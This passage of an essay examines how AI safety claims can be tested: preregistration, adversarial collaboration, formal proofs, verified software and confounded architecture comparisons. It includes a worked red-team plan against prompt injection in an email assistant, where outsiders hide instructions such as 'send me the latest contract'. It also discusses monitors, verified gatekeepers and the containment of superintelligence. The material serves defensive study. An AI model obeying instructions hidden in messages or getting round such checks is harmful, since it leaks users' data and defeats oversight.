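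Psychology has an equally large gap. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary articles and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. But researchers choose the format, and someone with a doubtful hypothesis may prefer a journal that promises to publish either way. Such hypotheses will fail more often under any rules. Registered reports also combine an advance plan with early review and a guarantee of publication, so even if the format does lower the share of positive results, any of these could be the cause. When other psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and left registered reports out, they found no robust difference in the share of positive results, so a plan that nobody reviews or enforces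 may not change much.

A smaller comparison is more relevant to safety claims because it comes from parapsychology, where most scientists think there is nothing to find. *Registered reports* analyses papers on topics such as extrasensory perception. In unregistered papers, 28.4% of 232 statistical tests were significant, against 8.4% of 131 tests in registered reports, and neither topic nor date explained the difference. If the effects don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold, which is close to the rate in registered reports. The 28.4% is then a rough estimate of how often unregistered work finds an effect that isn't there, which corresponds in a safety test to how often unsafe systems pass.

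### One experiment in 2,430 versions

People who experiment on AI agents have even more choices to make than psychologists do. Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, lists dozens. Experimenters pick the model, its version and how random its answers are. They decide which tools and how much memory the agent gets, how long it may think, and how to word and order its instructions. They also choose the tasks, the number of runs, whether to retry when the agent refuses, which runs to exclude, which measure to use and which models to mention in the paper.

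These choices can distort a safety result even when nobody intends to deceive. A tester who sees an agent misbehave may reasonably decide that the prompt was unclear, rewrite it and run the test again. If the tester stops rewriting when the agent behaves well, the published prompt is the one that made the agent look safe. The cost of recruiting and paying human volunteers limits how often a test on people can be repeated, but another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies.

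Vaccaro shows how much a researcher's choices can change a result. She tested models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She combined nine models with three kinds of system prompt (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend. On her scale, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The versions scored from below zero, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above one.

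A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could even have picked three models from different families that all agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences among the nine models and five questions. But real differences are as much of a problem for a safety claim as noise is, because a claim that covers every situation in its envelope has to hold in the worst of the 2,430 versions. One favourable version is very weak evidence that it would.

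Her remedy is a registration template for this kind of research. It asks for:

- the exact model version, settings and limits on computation, and every prompt word for word;
- the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, along with the prompt and version of any AI model that grades the answers;
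- how the researchers will treat refusals and malformed answers;
- for any check of robustness, the full list of variants, with a promise to report all of them;
- for a study in stages, the rule that will decide each next step;
- what data and code they will share, and a declaration that data collection has not begun.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration slows researchers down now that expense no longer does, and she seems right, since they can easily repeat a cheap experiment until they get the result they want. Publishing the code is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because other people can reproduce the final version but can't see the versions that the researchers discarded.

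Hardly anyone in AI preregisters tests yet. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that AI publication venues do not require preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they drew few submissions compared with the conference itself.

### When rivals write the plan together

A test plan is more demanding if the theory's opponents help write it. Supporters of two competing theories of consciousness tried this. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a leading part. Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi, and places it mainly towards the back of the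 human cortex.

Leaders of two rival camps in consciousness research put their names to *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The two camps and neutral researchers had agreed on the experiment, each theory's predictions, what would count as a pass or a failure, and how much weight each prediction deserved. Neutral teams then showed pictures of faces, objects and letters to 256 people while recording their brain activity in three ways. The theorists took no part in collecting or analysing the data. For two of the three kinds of recording, the analysts tuned their methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

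The results appeared in Nature as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, with nothing added by the front | At the front as well | Both areas held the category, such as face or object. The front held little or nothing about which way a face was turned |
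| How does the brain keep it up? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Short bursts at the front when the picture appears and when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted. The front showed no second burst |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and category areas, briefly | Neither pattern, on the registered measure |

The worst result for GNWT was the missing second burst. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, although the same method found it elsewhere. The worst result for IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, though the researchers had few electrodes in the relevant visual areas.

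Registering the measure in advance also made the synchrony result harder to report selectively. After the planned measure supported neither theory, the team tried a second one, and some of the recordings then agreed with GNWT. Ferrante and colleagues labelled this analysis exploratory. Without a registered measure, a supporter of GNWT could have published only the second analysis, and readers would have taken it for a confirmed prediction.

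The consortium declined to name a winner and let each side interpret the data itself, and neither camp gave up its theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither central prediction survived intact, and reports that supporters of GNWT have published their own interpretation. Researchers from both camps have also signed a plan for a further test in monkeys and mice (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that a theorist could revise the claims about brain areas, which the experiment tested, and keep the mathematical core of the theory.

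Other scientists thought this made the exercise misleading. The first results had come out in 2023, along with publicity about a 25-year-old bet on consciousness between the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that on 15 September that year, 124 scholars posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that even some critics of IIT objected to the letter and feared the accusation would damage the whole field.

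The signatories made a fuller case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Calculating phi for a brain would require working out how every part of it, at every scale of space and time, constrains its past and future. They argue that this is impossible even in principle, so no experiment on brain areas can test the claim that phi is consciousness. Yoshua Bengio is a contributing author, and his own Scientist AI depends on a claim about goals that nobody can observe directly.

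In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied that IIT has decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work behind it, and that the attack on it exposes a crisis in the mainstream view that IIT challenges. They also wrote that the open letter "had much fervor and little fact" (quoted in The New York Times, 2025).

The critics have a good point about the core of the theory, whatever one thinks of the word "pseudoscience". The two camps had agreed on what would count as a failure of each prediction, but not on what a failure would mean for the theory. AI architects could leave the same gap. They might register a prediction about one model, see it fail and still claim that the design is intrinsically safe. To prevent this, they have to state in the plan which part of the claim they will give up if the prediction fails.

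### Objections to registration

Registering a test plan in advance cannot fix a weak theory, as some psychologists have pointed out. A careful test of a vague claim gives a precise answer to a question that may not matter. But writing the plan shows an architecture's designers where their claim is vague. If they cannot say how many failures would change their minds, the claim isn't ready to be tested.

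Researchers also depart from their plans, sometimes for good reasons. Because recordings from inside the brain are hard to obtain, Ferrante and colleagues kept three patients who fell slightly short of the agreed standard on the task, and they disclosed this decision. Vaccaro accepts departures that researchers disclose and justify. For a safety claim, it would be reasonable to also ask for the results under the original and changed plans side by side.

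A dishonest developer can test a thousand versions in private and register the one that does best. Vaccaro's template doesn't prevent this, but it makes it riskier, since the developer would have to lie about the pilot tests and might have to hand over raw outputs that contradict the lie. Attacks that the developer has never seen are a better protection, because nobody can tune a system to them in advance.

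The last worry is that requiring people to follow a plan will stop them from exploring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar subjects. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This is reassuring, but the ratings cover only finished papers, so they can't show which ideas researchers never pursued.

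AI safety needs exploration more than most fields do, because unplanned tinkering can reveal hazards that no plan mentions. Registering tests in advance need not get in the way, since one collision refutes a universal claim even if it happens in an unregistered demonstration. Registration matters more for favorable results than for unfavorable ones, because people can produce favorable results by searching for them.

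### A worked registration

An invented company sells an office assistant that reads and answers email. It worries about outsiders who hide instructions in a message, such as "send me the latest contract". To block them, it splits the assistant in two. A *reader* model opens one message at a time, remembers nothing afterwards and can pass on only a short form with fields such as a date or an amount. A *planner* model sees the user's request and the forms, but never the messages, and decides what to send. Before testing the design, the company registers this plan:

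| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | However people train the two models, at most one attack campaign in 100 succeeds, because the model that reads an outsider's words can neither see other messages nor choose what to send |
| Hazard | The assistant sends an outsider a secret code that testers have planted in another message |
| Envelope | Office email. Attackers can send messages but cannot log in |
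| Capability | Models no stronger than one that the company names |
| Exclusions | Wrong dates or amounts in replies; a planner that someone has trained to obey a secret signal |
| Comparison system | The same models, training and tools, but the planner reads every message in full |
| Copies | Six of each system: two as sold, two retrained to work faster, two retrained to obey any instruction they find in a message |
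| Attack budget | 300 campaigns against each system, 50 per copy. Each lasts eight hours and may use 2,000 emails. Attackers have the source code and may use AI agents |
| Check on the attackers | They must succeed in at least 30 of the 100 campaigns against the comparison copies as sold, or the test is void |
| Usefulness | The split assistant completes at least 80% as many of 500 ordinary tasks as the comparison system |
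| Pass | No campaign succeeds |
| Failure threshold | Seven or more campaigns succeed |
| Withdrawal | The company withdraws the claim if the design reaches the failure threshold, or after a single leak from a copy that outside engineers find was built as published |

The pass and failure rules come from calculations. If one campaign in 100 would succeed in the long run, 300 campaigns would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and a less secure system would pass even less often. At the same rate, seven or more campaigns would succeed only about 3% of the time, so seven successes would be strong evidence against the claim. After one to six successes, the company earns no credit. It may repair the assistant and register a new test, but the old result stays public. These percentages assume that the campaigns are independent, which they won't be if attackers share their tricks. The company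 should therefore also register how many different attackers it will hire and report the results for each.

The comparison system makes the test severe. If the attackers cannot break an assistant that reads every message in full, their failure to break the split one proves little. Both systems get the same models and training, so that any difference between them can reasonably be attributed to the split. The usefulness rule is needed because an assistant could avoid leaks by never answering anyone.

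It is fair to retrain some copies to obey every instruction, because the company claims that safety does not depend on training. If the retrained copies leak and the others don't, the company has a well-trained assistant but no evidence that its architecture is safe.

The company agrees to withdraw its claim after a single leak from a correctly built copy, because no path for such a leak should exist if its mechanism works as claimed. It may blame the implementation only if the outside engineers find a departure from the published design and correcting it stops the same attack. Seven leaks end the claim even if building errors caused them, because customers' copies would contain such errors too.

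## What does a mathematical proof of safety establish?

Even if 300 attack campaigns against the office assistant all fail, the next one may succeed. A mathematical proof can rule out a failure in every case, including cases nobody has thought of, so many people who design safe architectures prefer proofs to tests. But a proof applies only to a description of the machine, and someone still has to examine the machine to check that it matches the description.

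### A correct proof and a speeding robot

Suppose the maker of the hospital delivery robot adds a speed limiter, because the robot should never exceed 5 km/h. Ten times a second, a small program reads the wheel sensor and leaves the motor on only if the reading is 4.5 km/h or less. The maker writes down three premises:

- the reading equals the true speed;
- with the motor on, the robot gains at most 0.5 km/h before the next reading, and with the motor off it gains nothing;
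- the robot starts at rest.

If the speed is at most 4.5 km/h at one reading, it is at most 5 at the next. If it is between 4.5 and 5, the motor stays off and the speed does not rise. Since the robot starts at rest, this proves that it never exceeds 5 km/h, however long it runs.

Then the sensor wears out and misses one wheel turn in six. At a true speed of 5.4 km/h it reads 4.5, so the program leaves the motor on and the robot can reach 5.9. The theorem is still true and the program has no bug, but the first premise is now false. A downhill ramp would make the second premise false. Even if every premise holds, the proof may not establish safety, because 5 km/h may be too fast for a corridor full of people on crutches.

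Proofs of safety all have this form:

(model and premises) implies specification.

The model is the mathematical description of the robot, and the specification is the formal statement of what the robot must or must not do. The theorems behind Scientist AI and behind the off switch in assistance games are also conditional on their premises. Duhem's formula is conditional too, and the premises correspond to its auxiliary assumptions. A proof is useful because the maker has to write down most of the premises, so investigators know where to start after an accident. The list is seldom complete, though. For example, the robot's maker also assumed, without writing it down, that the chip runs the program correctly.

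A proof that assumes less about the sensor holds in more situations. Suppose the maker assumes only that the true speed is never more than 1.25 times the reading, and lowers the cut-off from 4.5 to 3.6 km/h. The true speed at the cut-off is then at most 4.5 km/h, so the original proof applies again, even with the worn sensor. However, the lower cut-off makes the robot slower, and with a perfect sensor it never exceeds 4.1 km/h.

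### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), a larger group that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a broader family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. They would like AI to become safer in the way that bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

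Besides the AI, a guaranteed safe system has a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and the verifier checks that those effects meet the specification. The verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check. The AI can be a black box, because the guarantee applies to the whole system.

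Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of their levels.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
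| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges go by intuition | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers who stop after a finite time know how much they haven't covered, and at level 10 people can read and check the proof themselves. But the paper rates the verifier, the world model and the safety specification on independent scales, so a level 9 proof can rely on a level 1 world model. That proof would be rigorous, but it would only be about a simulator that nobody can inspect.

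The risk of an error in the world model also grows with the number of steps. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will meet the specification. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A robot that takes ten readings a second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

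### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) thinks such a model is out of reach for the hazards people worry about most. His first example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

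His hardest case is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Mapping a millionth of one brain took researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). He expects AI to help with proofs but not much with models or measurements until it is superhuman, which would be too late. Even with a valid proof, a buyer cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine they received, and this is harder still for a chatbot accessed over the internet.

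Dickson takes his opponents to promise a failure rate of zero, which is a stronger claim than some of them make. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven limit on the probability of harm. One of their examples is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof requires a list of forbidden sequences, which is much easier to provide than a simulated body. The list also protects much less, because it would not include a new pathogen.

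*Provably Safe AI* (Omohundro and Goldhaber, 2024), published ten days before Dickson's critique, anticipates part of it. The plan proposes 14 projects, such as formal models of mechanical engineering, with AI expected to do most of the work. In the discussion below the plan, Omohundro accepts that any security proof holds only against a specified class of attackers. He also doubts that anyone should try to verify a huge neural network. Instead, he would make the network write a simple control program and prove that program safe. If it can't, he writes, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter replied that this rule would be cripplingly uncompetitive if applied to every potentially dangerous use. They disagree about how much useful work simple, provable programs can do, and so far neither has much evidence.

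Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, answered Dickson. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if no one knows the exact temperature. Formal methods researchers call this a sound over-approximation, and the robot's lower cut-off speed is a simple case. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a cautious backup system when the two diverge.

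A guarantee depends on premises, and a monitor can detect when one of them fails. A commenter on the same essay was therefore wrong to say that nobody who believed in a guarantee would need a monitor. The commenter also called the hope of useful over-approximations "risible", and that objection is harder to dismiss. Omohundro illustrates the problem with a program that computes x − x for x between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two values as unrelated can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. In a large network, this imprecision can build up over many steps until the bounds rule nothing out. Better methods track how the values are related, but they take more computing time.

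Dickson seems right about open-ended hazards such as misinformation, where nobody knows in advance which people a model would have to include. His argument is weaker for machines whose safety proofs depend on a few measurable premises, like the speed limiter. A proof can justify crediting such a machine with intrinsic safety if its maker also provides evidence that the premises hold.

### How verified software has held up

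Programmers have been proving properties of software for decades, and other researchers have tried hard to find bugs in the proven software. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, is a good test case because its mistakes end up in other people's programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues ran random programs through a range of compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose central part came with a computer-checked proof. They found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, but after about six processor-years of testing, they had found no wrong translation in the verified part.

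This was a severe test, because the same method found wrong translations in every other compiler it was used on. The result is good evidence that proofs can prevent the errors they address.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols themselves. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and from mistakes in the specifications and verification tools. Some of the false assumptions were about how the network or the file system behaves.

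Attackers have also broken into some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their chips, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. A proof about the software alone would not rule out Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

The best field result comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme plan from May 2026, reports that HACMS's verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a helicopter that carries people. An AI architect who offers a proof should expect the same pattern, with few failures inside the verified part and most around its edges, so testers should concentrate on the edges.

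### Cryptography as a model

RESI hopes to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secret messages. Its founders are two cryptographers, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute. In their account, people used to invent codes, see them broken and patch them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and invented schemes that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Some of those schemes have withstood decades of attack.

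Some cryptographers think their field oversells its proofs. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued this in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they first circulated in 2004. A typical security proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is very hard, such as factoring large numbers. But the reduction can be so inefficient that the proof guarantees very little. Suppose factoring takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction turns an attack into a factoring method that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long. The proof then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

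Published proofs can also be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed OAEP, a way of preparing messages for the widely used RSA encryption system, and engineers adopted it partly because it came with a proof of security. Seven years later Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other cryptographers soon repaired the proof for RSA, but the new version guaranteed less security for a given key size.

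Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood both the philosophy and the theory of the field. Defenders of security proofs also point out that a precise definition is useful even when an attack succeeds, because people can use it to work out whether to fix the scheme, the assumption or the definition. The two sides agree fairly closely on what a reduction establishes but disagree about how useful it is to someone choosing a system. Koblitz and Menezes have the stronger point there, because buyers tend to take "provable" to mean "unbreakable".

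Even cryptography's successes rest on unproven assumptions as well as proofs. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but people believe it because talented mathematicians have spent decades failing to find a fast method. AI safety has no assumption with a comparable record. Its hazards are also harder to define than "an outsider reads the message", and a commenter with experience in cryptography told Omohundro that even that field's much simpler concepts took decades to define precisely. RESI's founders list definitions and impossibility results among their goals, and they plan to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. They have announced no results so far and have yet to choose the leaders and topics of their working groups.

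### Is safety undecidable?

Some critics argue that computer scientists already have the impossibility result that matters, Rice's theorem from 1953. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. Never doing harm seems to be such a property.

The argument relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. *The hard problem of hard alignment*, a blog post, applies this result to chatbots. For any program T, one can build a chatbot that simulates T one step at a time and writes a harmless sentence after each step. If T ever stops, the chatbot writes a sentence that advocates violence. A perfect safety checker would report that this chatbot is safe if T runs forever and unsafe if T stops.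 It could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. A reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), said that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety. The reply is right, and the reason is in the logic. Rice's theorem rules out this:

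a checker that gives the right verdict on every program.

It leaves room for this:

a restricted class of programs, and a checker that gives the right verdict on every program in that class.

The speed limiter belongs to such a class, and its proof took a few lines. Designers can build a program that they know how to check instead of accepting an arbitrary one.

A checker can also leave some cases undecided. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", but a regulator can give up completeness. A checker that rejects every system it cannot verify will reject some safe systems but never pass one that is unsafe under its model. The difficulty is then practical, because the checker is helpful only if it accepts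 some useful systems.

Real computers have finite memories, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to any one of them. An engineer could in principle check every state the machine can reach, but a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Gumbau Mezquita shows that a single checker for finite machines of every size runs into a similar barrier. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly in every case.

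These results do limit claims about architectures. Language models with external memory can simulate any program, so no algorithm can decide, for every system such a design allows, whether it is safe. A designer who wants a proof that covers every possible set of weights has to restrict what the design can do, for instance by placing a simple, verified limiter between the model and the motors.

### Machines that halt

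*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that designers should restrict the architecture. Melo and colleagues accept that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given test of good behaviour. But designers could build systems only from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt, which means reaching a final state after a finite number of steps.

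A programmer can easily guarantee halting by adding a counter that ends every run after a million steps. But a system can cause harm before it halts, as when a robot drives into a patient and then switches itself off. Halting helps mainly because it limits how long a run can do damage and lets testers simulate any single run to its end.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that are guaranteed to halt. For example, a program could take a number n, simulate another program T for n steps and then stop, doing something harmful only if T has finished by then. Every run ends, and anyone can check a particular n by running the program. But deciding whether any n at all leads to harm requires deciding whether T ever halts, which is the undecidable halting problem.

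The proposal to build from proven operations is more promising, but it works only for some kinds of property. Let S be the set of safe states, and suppose that operations f and g each take every state in S to a state in S. Then any sequence of f and g does so too. The speed limiter's proof works this way. Checking that each operation looks harmless on its own doesn't give the same guarantee. Reading a contract and sending an email are each harmless, but an office assistant that reads the contract and then sends an email may leak it. To prove the assistant safe, the designer has to count "holding the contract" as part of the state and forbid sending email to outsiders from that state.

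Someone also has to supply the test of good behaviour. Melo and colleagues leave this to a "judge function" that would capture human values, which is the level 7 specification nobody knows how to write. They make a good argument for restricting architectures before building them. But as evidence for intrinsic safety, a proof of halting covers only one hazard, a system that never stops running, and does not cover injuries or leaks.

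### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, people verified little software, mainly because it took so much labour. The seL4 proof, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in 2009, took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. AI is now taking over much of that labour. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny (a language made for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team is using the method to build a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

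There is no need to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a separate program checks each step. Tegmark's checker is only about 300 lines of Python. This kind of checker catches errors like the gap in OAEP's security proof, because it doesn't skip steps that look obvious.

AI progress has also changed the largest public effort in the field. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA cancelled a planned strand on specialised AI because it expected general-purpose models to gain most of the needed skills anyway. It moved the strand's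 £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and its leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall. Such a firewall would be valuable, but it protects other systems from AI and does not make an AI architecture safe.

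Making proofs easier to produce has not made it easier to find out whether their premises are true. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI produces more proofs, and the programme is funding tools that help people audit them. AI can help with this auditing, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. But if the hospital robot's maker asks an AI to prove that the *reading* never exceeds 5 km/h, the AI will probably succeed, and the worn sensor will still let the robot go faster than that. To find out whether the sensor is accurate, someone has to compare it with another instrument on robots that have been in use for a while.

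A bet from 2024 illustrates the same difficulty. Omohundro and Goldhaber had proposed, among other projects, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticised the whole approach in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that it would not work. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has verified a design and made at least three copies of the lock. If they have, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber later put his own chances of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

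Several people in the discussion asked what would count as picking the lock. One asked about a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and cuts whose depth adjusts electronically. If the specification left out such devices, a burglar with one could open the door even if the proof were flawless.

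## Is it the architecture that makes the system safe?

Few AI architectures come with a proof of safety. More often, researchers build a system with a new architecture, compare it with an older system and report that the new one does less harm. But the two systems usually differ in other ways too. The new one may have been trained on better data, by a better method or at a larger size, or it may do less harm simply because it is less capable overall. When several possible causes change together, a problem called confounding, the comparison can't show which one reduced the harm.

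### Four robots instead of two

Suppose the maker of the hospital delivery robot releases a new model with a redesigned planner. The maker has also trained the planner on new video of crowded corridors. In 10,000 trips through a test corridor full of moving dummies, the old model has 60 collisions and the new one has 20. The maker announces that the new design prevents two-thirds of collisions.

To check this, an engineer builds the two robots the maker left out, one with the old planner and new training, and one with the new planner and old training.

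| Collisions in 10,000 trips | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 60 | 21 |
| New design | 58 | 20 |

The new training reduces collisions by 39 in the old design and by 38 in the new one. The new design reduces them by two under the old training and by one under the new, and differences that small easily arise by chance. Nearly all of the apparent gain from the new design therefore came from the training, and the hospital could have had it by retraining its old robots.

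If the new design had produced about 20 collisions under both kinds of training, the maker would have had some evidence that it works regardless of training. If the robot with both changes had improved while the other three still had about 60 collisions each, the changes would work only in combination. The maker could honestly sell that combination, but could not promise that the robot would stay safe after a hospital retrained it.

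A safety gain that remains after this comparison may still come from a different part of the design than the one the architect credits. The engineer can check with an ablation, which means removing the supposed mechanism and leaving everything else unchanged. In a robot built to LeCun's objective-driven design, the engineer would switch off the guardrail costs. If collisions don't increase, the guardrails weren't preventing them. Since removing almost any part can disrupt a robot's behavior, the engineer should also run a separate test that removes a part of similar size that isn't supposed to affect safety, and compare the results.

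Other teams should then build the robot from its published description, because the original team's code may contain a helpful detail that the description leaves out. They should also train several copies, because a single good robot may be the result of luck.

Finally, the comparison between the old and new designs has to be repeated as the systems become more capable. An architect who claims that the new design is safe up to a certain level of capability has to show that its rate of harm stays below the promised limit at every level up to that one, and that the gap between its rate and the old design's does not close. If the new design prevents 40 collisions among simple robots, 20 among better ones and five among the best, nobody should assume that it will help the next generation.

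### Vision transformers

Researchers have done much of this program on image recognition. A convolutional network recognizes a picture by passing small filters across it. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and compares every patch with every other, an operation called self-attention. By 2021, some researchers had concluded that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks, meaning harder to fool with doctored images and better at handling unusual ones.

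Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these comparisons were unfair. A typical one compared a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters (weights) to a transformer with about 86 million, and the two had been trained differently. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters, to DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, at 76.9% and 76.8%. The table shows their accuracy on harder images.

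| Test | Convolutional network, usual set-up | Convolutional network, after changes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny hostile changes to the whole image | 32.3% | 40.3%, with a new activation function | 40.3% |
| Hostile patches stuck on the image | 19.7% | 52.4%, with more varied training images | 47.7% |
| Difficult natural photographs | 3.2% | 6.3%, with the best training found | 12.2% |

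The transformer resisted patches better than the convolutional network because its training had included images that the researchers had cut up and mixed together. Once the convolutional network trained on similar images, it did better than the transformer.

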